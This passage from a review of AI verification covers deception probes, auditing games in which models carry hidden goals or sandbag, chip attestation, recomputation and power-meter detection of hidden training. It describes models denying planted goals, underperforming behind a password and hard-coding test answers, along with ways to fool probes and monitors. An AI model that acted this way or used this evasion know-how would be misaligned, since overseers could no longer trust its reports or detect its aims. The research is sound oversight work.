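so the probe is right in about 9% of its alarms. To be right half the time, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% without catching any fewer lies, and the *AgentDecept* figures suggest that stricter thresholds can be costly. Long tasks make matters worse. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of an agent's turns, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of innocent 50-turn tasks.

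A probe like this may still be worth running. It reduces the number of answers that need a slower, more careful check from 100,000 to 1,094, and misses only five lies. That isn't enough to clear a model, even though only about one in 20,000 unflagged answers is deceptive. If the misses were random, the probe would soon flag a model that lied regularly. But the probe may be unable to detect one whole kind of deception, and then it will miss every instance, however many answers the verifier checks.

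### When the model, the data or the training changes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing, and to deny doing so. With customers on the free tier, the model behaved like the original. A probe for detecting knowing falsehoods caught 94% of the false denials on business accounts, with 2% false alarms. On the free tier, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, which is no better than chance at that threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. The probe cannot catch a denial that the model does not represent as false, so an auditor who used a free account would get a clean result.

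The same researchers tested seven other models with planted goals. Across all eight, counting Bird Labs on its business tier, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The 63% rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. In every case the questioner asked about a specific goal, which a real auditor would have to guess. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie. It did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their main probe.

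Probes sometimes carry over to new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs mostly on artificial conversations, then used them to monitor agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of 14 scenarios, the probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But the researchers used the test data to choose the thresholds for comparing detection rates. A verifier has to set a threshold in advance, so the real false-alarm rate may be higher. On a second set of longer tasks, general questions about the agent's conduct caused too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

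A probe is also trained on the activations of one model. If the developer retrains that model, the meaning of a direction in its activations can change, and someone has to check the probe again on new examples of honesty and lying. For hidden aims, the behaviour that matters most, examples are hard to get because nobody has a collection of real cases to train on.

How a model acquired a behaviour also affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find it with activation oracles and other tools. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the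 time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% for the method closest to real development, in which the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data.

Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are probably not just noise. But the models had only about a billion weights each, and larger ones might give different results. The best results generally came from comparing a model with a version from before it had the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural version to compare with. If an unwanted aim develops gradually, a developer may not know which earlier version was free of it.

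### Auditing games

Researchers test auditors and their tools together in auditing games. One group plants a secret in a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the aim of pleasing the automated scorer that rates answers during training, and trained it to conceal that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four auditing teams discovered it.

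Seth and Sankarapu treat this game as the main positive case for interpretability, because teams with internal tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But the more successful teams had the training data as well as the tools, and training data can reveal an aim even to someone who never examines the model's activations. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of broad access than for the value of any one tool.

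In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the game harder by including models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. The red team could also add distracting habits to any of the models, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes.

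The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled the other three models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours, during which it could also retrain the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. The probes had correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the blue team could not tell which signals to trust. With only five models and one blue team, the game gives no reliable error rate, but it does show that people who control a model's training can defeat auditors who have its weights.

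When a model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, training it on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance in every case. This training sometimes improved other models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A verifier who only needs to know what a model can do might not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so that researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt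 succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many versions | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
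| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Among models with the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations. Among models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

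Part of the problem was that the investigator failed to follow up on good clues. One model cheated on coding problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder pointed to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 attempts to 8, while two of the black-box tools found the bias in 15.

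Every *AuditBench* model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Its results still suggest that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this sort, and uses a method that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% average success rate for the hardest group of models, it would fall to about 8%. Repeating the search would help less than these figures suggest, because an investigator tends to miss the same things each time.

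### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these experiments rely on planted behaviours, because researchers need to know the right answer to mark the auditors' work. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did without them. They ran models on real user conversations, had an AI investigator pick out surprising behaviour, and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could return in 26 of 30 attempts. The investigator traced the error to the names of two parameters. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

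The researchers used such experiments to test how useful explanations are. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor either worked from the transcript alone or could also consult one of three tools for reading the model's internals: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for both models studied and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

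Karvonen and colleagues propose an explanation for why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret tends to show up as something out of place. For example, a secret word may be active inside the model although nobody in the conversation has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt, so the tools have to show how it is linked to the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions almost always covered both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

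This result means that success with planted behaviours is a poor guide to how often a tool would find a natural one. Tests on planted behaviours could also underestimate a tool, since Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately trained to fool auditors may be harder to catch than one that picked up a bad habit by accident. The experiment doesn't prove that internal tools would miss a natural hidden aim. The behaviours it covered were mostly oddities and mistakes, and a real hidden aim might stand out as planted ones do. The researchers also barred the predictor from steering or patching, because these would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

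Another approach is to ask models about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and their predictions improved considerably. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well. The models had apparently learned facts about their behaviour that an outsider could also learn, and there was no sign that they were consulting their internal state.

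### Should oversight use internal evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators who already test models before release to be able to run probes, patching and comparisons of a model before and after training. They propose a voluntary pilot and legal wording that limits how much behavioural tests count as proof, because those tests can miss a well-hidden aim. An earlier, more ambitious proposal by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu would have developers design models for inspection and keep records that let auditors, certifiers and insurers trace a decision to the internal computation behind it. The two papers share two authors and come from the same company, Lexsi Labs, so neither is independent support for the other.

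Information about a hidden aim must exist in some form, because two copies of a model that would behave differently in the same future situation must differ somewhere in their weights or in the software around them. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find and read that difference today. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to do this alone. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theatre", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny.

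Others put more weight on that danger. Szablewski and colleagues say their findings cast doubt on the reliability of current methods, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A law requiring a clean probe result before release could make this worse, because it would give developers a reason to look for a probe that gave one, or to train the model until the existing probe stopped raising alarms. The sandbagging game shows that this kind of interference can work. A verifier who did not trust the developer would need to build its own probes and run them on the model's weights, which outsiders can rarely do.

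Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, suggest judging interpretability research by its practical results. They consider a finding useful if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and they say a method should beat simpler alternatives such as changing the prompt. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. They still think interpretability is needed to fully establish what a model is aiming for, but they want researchers to show in the meantime that their methods help with real problems.

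Monitoring is probably the best-supported use of interpretability so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, because probes matched or beat monitors that read only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. A developer can follow this advice without claiming that its model has no hidden aims. It needs only an inexpensive probe that catches some lies and a good procedure for identifying false alarms.

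Anthropic already uses internal evidence in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model behaved differently. This is a sensible way to address evaluation awareness, and better than waiting for a model to write that it suspects a test. But if the behaviour stays the same, recognition may have made no difference, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing.

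Karvonen and colleagues observe that the card for Claude Mythos 5 also uses interpretability mainly for questions that nobody can check any other way, such as whether the model was privately reasoning about its grader. They add that Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the answers. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

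## Can outsiders check what AI chips were used for?

Tests and probes cover only the models that verifiers can access. A developer could show inspectors one model while secretly training another. Many proposals for international agreements therefore start with the chips, which are harder to hide than a model. As of late 2026, researchers can often tell what a single chip is doing, though some ways of disguising the work still fool them. Nobody has shown that outsiders can do this in a large data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

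### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues divide the problem by whether the developer has reported the work. For declared use, the verifier has to confirm that the developer produced its models and outputs as it described, and that the models, data and code meet the rules' requirements, such as an acceptable score on a test of dangerous abilities. For undeclared use, the verifier has to confirm that known data centres did no unreported work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

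A verifier needs to know both that all the work was reported and that the reports are accurate. If a state trains a well-tested model in one building and an undeclared, forbidden one next door, every check on the declared model will pass. If the verifier knows that a data centre reported all its work but cannot check the reports, the operator can describe a hacking model as a translation model.

Baker and colleagues describe a framework with six layers of verification. It covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which keeps inspectors out of smaller ones. Three layers are technical: security features built into chips, network taps that copy the data passing between machines, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue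 that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. They also warn that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The technical layers mostly concern data centres the verifier already knows about, since finding hidden ones is largely a job for intelligence agencies.

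### Making the numbers add up

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier checks the register, then works out whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

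10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

If the developer declared 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about 6 × 10^24 are missing from its account. That is about a fifth of the total, or roughly what 2,000 of the chips would do in 90 days. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since it disappears if the chips achieved 32% of their maximum instead of 40%. The verifier therefore needs to measure how much computation the chips did before accusing the developer.

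The accuracy of that measurement sets the size of the run that could escape notice. If the verifier can measure the total only to within 5%, a hidden run of up to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations could pass for measurement error. That is equivalent to 500 chips working for the whole 90 days, or all 10,000 working for four and a half days. The hidden run could be about twice as large if the measurement reads 5% low and the verifier also ignores discrepancies below 5% to avoid false accusations.

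The same percentage error leaves more computation unaccounted for at a larger site. With 200,000 chips, a 5% error amounts to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, as much as the smaller data centre could do in total. Metering groups of chips separately helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out when the verifier adds up the readings, but it helps much less if the operator can make every meter err in the same direction.

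### Signed records from the chips

The most direct approach is attestation, in which the chips produce their own records. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip starts up, it calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with the secret key. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

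In the same way, a chip can sign a hash of the weights it has loaded, which lets a verifier confirm that the model serving customers is the one that passed a test, without receiving the weights. Chips could also attest to their location. A server in a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

All of this depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Ordinary readings of a chip's power use and temperature are even less reliable evidence. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that these readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones.

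Rival states have the further problem that one of them, or a company under its influence, may have made the chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya advises against trying to build complex chips that two rivals could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

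### Recording the traffic

Cankaya, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that does not require both sides to trust the chips. Inspectors first enclose a group of servers so that all data going in or out crosses a few monitored cables. A tap on each cable copies the data and hashes it in batches. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.

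Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the developer for the data behind them. The developer feeds that data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building. These computers check that the data still matches the hashes, repeat the work it describes, and check whether that work was permitted. For example, they might check that the model was on an approved list, or that the chips were doing inference (running a finished model to answer requests) rather than training. Only the verdict leaves the building. The developer cannot predict which hashes the verifier will choose, and cannot alter the data afterwards without changing its hash.

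Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because the developer, the verifier and a third party each supply a machine. All three machines receive the same inputs, and a verdict is released only if they agree. Optical splitters distribute the inputs. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine with a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to the tap itself by having processors from parties that distrust each other check the hashes.

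A check can fail in several ways. If the developer cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If repeating the work gives a different result, the developer may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three machines produce different results from one another, someone has to investigate the machines.

This is still only a design, and it suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model to customers while exchanging fairly little data with the outside. Chips in a training run constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so the enclosure might have to surround the whole cluster, or else the taps would have to sample much faster links. An operator might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks inspectors could hold such leaks below about a thousand bits a second, which is far more achievable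 than stopping them completely.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Recomputation means repeating declared work to see whether it gives the same result. This is difficult because AI chips round off their sums, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time. A verifier who allows for such differences may also fail to detect cheating.

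DiFR reduces this slack by having the developer and the verifier share a random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices. To choose a token, the model gives each candidate a score ℓ, and the software adds random noise g multiplied by a temperature T, which sets how varied the answers are. The candidate with the highest total wins. With the same seed, both sides add the same noise, so an honest developer's choice can differ from the verifier's only because of rounding. For each token, the verifier calculates

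gap = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

where v is the token that the verifier would have chosen and p is the one that the developer reported. The gap is zero if they match. A small gap suggests rounding, and a large one suggests that the developer ran something else.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. Subtler changes were harder to detect. With one model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to tell apart from ordinary rounding differences when the two sides used different types of chip. The checks take fairly little computation, because a chip can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

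Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduces the rounding exactly. The developer must record details such as the chip type, software version and number of requests in each batch. A verifier can then imitate the original chip's arithmetic in software, even on a different type of Nvidia chip, and treat any mismatch as suspicious. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small model, with software that is not yet efficient.

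The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the work. If 3,000 randomly chosen re-runs all match what was reported, the verifier can say with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than one report in a thousand is false. The number of re-runs needed is the same for a data centre of any size, but it assumes that re-running the work behind a false report always reveals a mismatch.

Sampling is much better at detecting sustained cheating than brief cheating. If one request in 100,000 breaks the rules, checking 3,000 requests a day gives only a 3% chance of finding a violation on any given day, but a 95% chance of finding at least one over 100 days. Sampling would therefore probably catch a state that depended on a forbidden model all year, but not one that needed it for a single afternoon.

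### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for sealed computers. It lets the verifier confirm mathematically that a model matching an agreed hash produced a given answer, without revealing anything about the weights. Generating a proof takes far longer than running the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Since a model normally makes one pass for each token it writes, the second system would need more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, on top of 23 days of preparation.

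Cankaya is more optimistic, because a verifier can check a finished answer in a single pass and needs to check only a sample. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and 100 of those chips, set aside for the purpose, would produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same result, if the computation required keeps growing as it has in tests on much smaller models.

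These proofs also cover only a close approximation of the computation, because they work with whole numbers and AI chips do not. Nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside a proof. Even a perfect proof of the declared work provides no information about chips the developer did not declare.

### What a power meter can rule out

To find undeclared work, a verifier has to measure the chips themselves. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable should put a limit on the work they could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is when the operator is trying to cheat. They write the total energy E as

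E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ is the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each kind uses, and E₀ covers everything else, such as idling. The verifier sees only E, and can raise an alarm only if E is higher than the declared work could honestly require.

The weakness is that operations vary in how much energy they use. Across the kinds of operation the researchers measured on an Nvidia A100 chip, energy use varied by a factor of about 25. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation might take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip is multiplying. An operator can do the work at 1.10, claim that it took 2.19, and have 1.09 picojoules left over per operation. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the leftover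 energy is enough for about two hidden operations per declared one. The remaining limit is whether the chip has time to run them.

The table below gives the worst case as the verifier learns more, with each row adding to what the verifier knows in the row above. The last column applies the fractions to the 10,000-chip data centre, which could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured single A100s and have not extended the result to whole data centres.

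| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared work's number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Energy needed when the verifier re-runs the declared work | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

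The first figure can exceed 1 because the chip runs 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. It may be too pessimistic, since it assumes the best case for the cheat in every respect at once. When Kimpson and colleagues built a real schedule for hiding work, they reached 0.41. The lower rows require things that verifiers do not have yet. For example, re-running the declared work helps very little unless the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet reliably observe from outside. Even in the last row, a cheat could hide a run about three times as large as the one a 5% error would conceal.

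### Recognising training from its electrical signature

Sensors are better at identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than the amount. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second stretches. Using 930 recordings, they built a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training is a distinct change in the current when the chip updates the model's weights.

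They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. Three hardly worked against a classifier that had been trained on the other disguises. The most effective disguise updated only a small set of extra weights and mixed those updates with ordinary inference. The classifier detected this between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule for detecting the brief dip in power during an update. All four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

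A classifier like this has to be trained on examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried training a detector only on permitted work and having it flag anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods that contained hidden training, which was disguised in five different ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds.

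It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and the chip was idle for almost all of that time. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless, so each one needs an explanation.

The biggest weakness is that the verifier has to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still detected ordinary training and raised no extra alarms, so the verifier would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Kimpson recommends regularly testing such monitors with both disguised and obvious training.

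Detectors can also fail when someone else uses them. Kimpson tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One misidentified every period of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the disguises. The two projects used the same kind of probe but different sampling rates and workloads, so the failures do not prove that either classifier is bad. However, a verifier at an unfamiliar data centre could face the same problem.

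Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training with a single meter for the whole site. Chips in a large training run calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. In simulations, a program that followed this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

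Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to hide training from the program, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each step defeated it. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small experiments, varying the work also meant that the model needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same quality. That might not stop a determined state, but it would make a secret run larger and so easier to find in other ways. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and the program would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

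### The 2026 test systems

Two companies are now trying to combine these parts into working systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that uses network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. It presents the work as a response to a July 2026 call by people from the major AI developers for tools to pace automated AI development. Such a system might check, for example, the claim that a group of chips is doing only inference.

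In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the startup Lucid Computing says it is fitting equipment to two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. It combines signed records from the chips with power readings and a network card that restricts traffic. The institute's red team will try to break it by faking the signed records and power readings, sending data through hidden channels and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan beforehand, and the results will be public whatever they are.

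Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. In the 10,000-chip example, a 10% error could hide 3.1 × 10^24 operations. The target applies to standard benchmarks, in which nobody is choosing low-power operations to make room for hidden ones, so the error could be much larger if someone were cheating.

Red teams have published little about complete systems. The attacks on power sensors came mostly from the researchers who built the detectors, and an outside team may find weaknesses those researchers missed. Lucid cites a progress report by Amodo that rates the algorithms for recomputation as much further along than the systems around them. Security for the computers that repeat the work, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security are all rated "not on track", and nobody has begun red-teaming recomputation. Lucid says that its system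 would not be good enough for a treaty, and that expanding from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. Both companies would benefit from more interest in verification, so these admissions are more convincing than their optimistic claims.

Baker and colleagues list other problems that researchers still need to solve. A verifier needs a way to show, from the traffic inside a cluster, that the cluster did only the declared work. It also needs a way to recognise code and data that a developer has designed to pass partial re-runs. If it relies on security features built into chips, it needs to confirm that the finished chip matches its published design.

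### How soon it could work

The most optimistic timetables assume that verifiers can add equipment to existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. It would be a secure processor beside an AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought most other methods would need years of research. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months using parts already on sale, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast. Lucid is allowing 18 months to get from early components to a system that a red team has attacked.

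Even equipment made from ordinary parts can be sabotaged in the supply chain. A network tap, for example, needs a processor to turn pulses of light into data, and Cankaya notes that it can take years to secure such processors well enough for even one country's security agencies. Using several devices from different countries makes sabotage harder, but only if they do not share a hidden flaw.

Secrecy may be the harder condition to meet, since the sealed computers would handle weights and customers' data. A dishonest verifier could program its machine to give a wrong answer, which would block the verdict and leak one bit of information. Cankaya therefore suggests a limit on how many such faults the parties will tolerate. The limit also has to allow for real faults, and deciding whether a mismatch came from a malfunction or a violation of the agreement is partly a political question.

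Cankaya would rely on guards, cameras and surprise inspections to prevent tampering, because no seal is certain to withstand a powerful state. An attacker could also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in private, but the attack on the real system would have to defeat every layer at once on the first attempt.

Some of these problems are easier to solve if governments allow more access. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They also suggest limiting the cables that connect chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing a model or its data. However, new methods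 of training across slow connections could make the limit less effective.

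## What can auditors and insiders verify within a company?

Records of chip use can show how much computing a company did, and perhaps what kind, but not whether staff ran the required safety tests before a release or what managers did when a test went badly. A verifier can learn these things only by working inside the company or hearing from someone who does.

### What no test of a model reveals

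Suppose a developer runs 40 safety tests on a new model, gets bad results on ten and publishes only the other 30. An outsider who repeats the published tests will get the same good results and can't tell from the model's answers that there were ten more tests. An auditor with the complete test log would find them quickly.

Procedures are just as hard to see from outside. If a company requires its safety team to approve each release, outsiders cannot tell from the model whether the team approved it or a manager overruled them. Outsiders also cannot test a model they don't know exists. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend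 on the controls around a model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.

METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Nobody could have discovered this gap by questioning a finished model. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

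Auditors who can read a company's private documents may also interpret its published report differently. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement, though not false, sounded more certain than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

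### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For a few weeks or months: the outputs and written reasoning of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | Most of what the company says, including that it is hiding nothing | Possible already |
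| AAL-2, moderate | For several months at least: some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of chip use, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | For years: the weights of every model, training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
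| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: all of the above, tamper-evident records from across the company's computers, and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or has broken well-studied cryptography | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and negligence but are much less likely to find deliberate fraud. For example, if a company claims that its new model passed an internal review before release, an AAL-1 auditor reads the written policy, interviews a few key people and mostly accepts their account. An AAL-2 auditor also reads the completed checklist and the records of the decision, repeats a sample of the tests, and checks statistically that customers are getting the model that the auditors examined. These additional checks could reveal that the company had published only its best results, if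 the sample included the relevant tests, but they would not reveal a second model that the company had kept out of all the records it handed over.

AAL-3 auditors would follow major decisions as they happened and use records of chip use to look for unreported training. Those records would have to be hard to falsify, so the unsolved problems in chip monitoring also limit company audits. Even then, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for cases such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement. AAL-4 would use several independently chosen audit teams, and the auditors would destroy sample chips to check for tampering.

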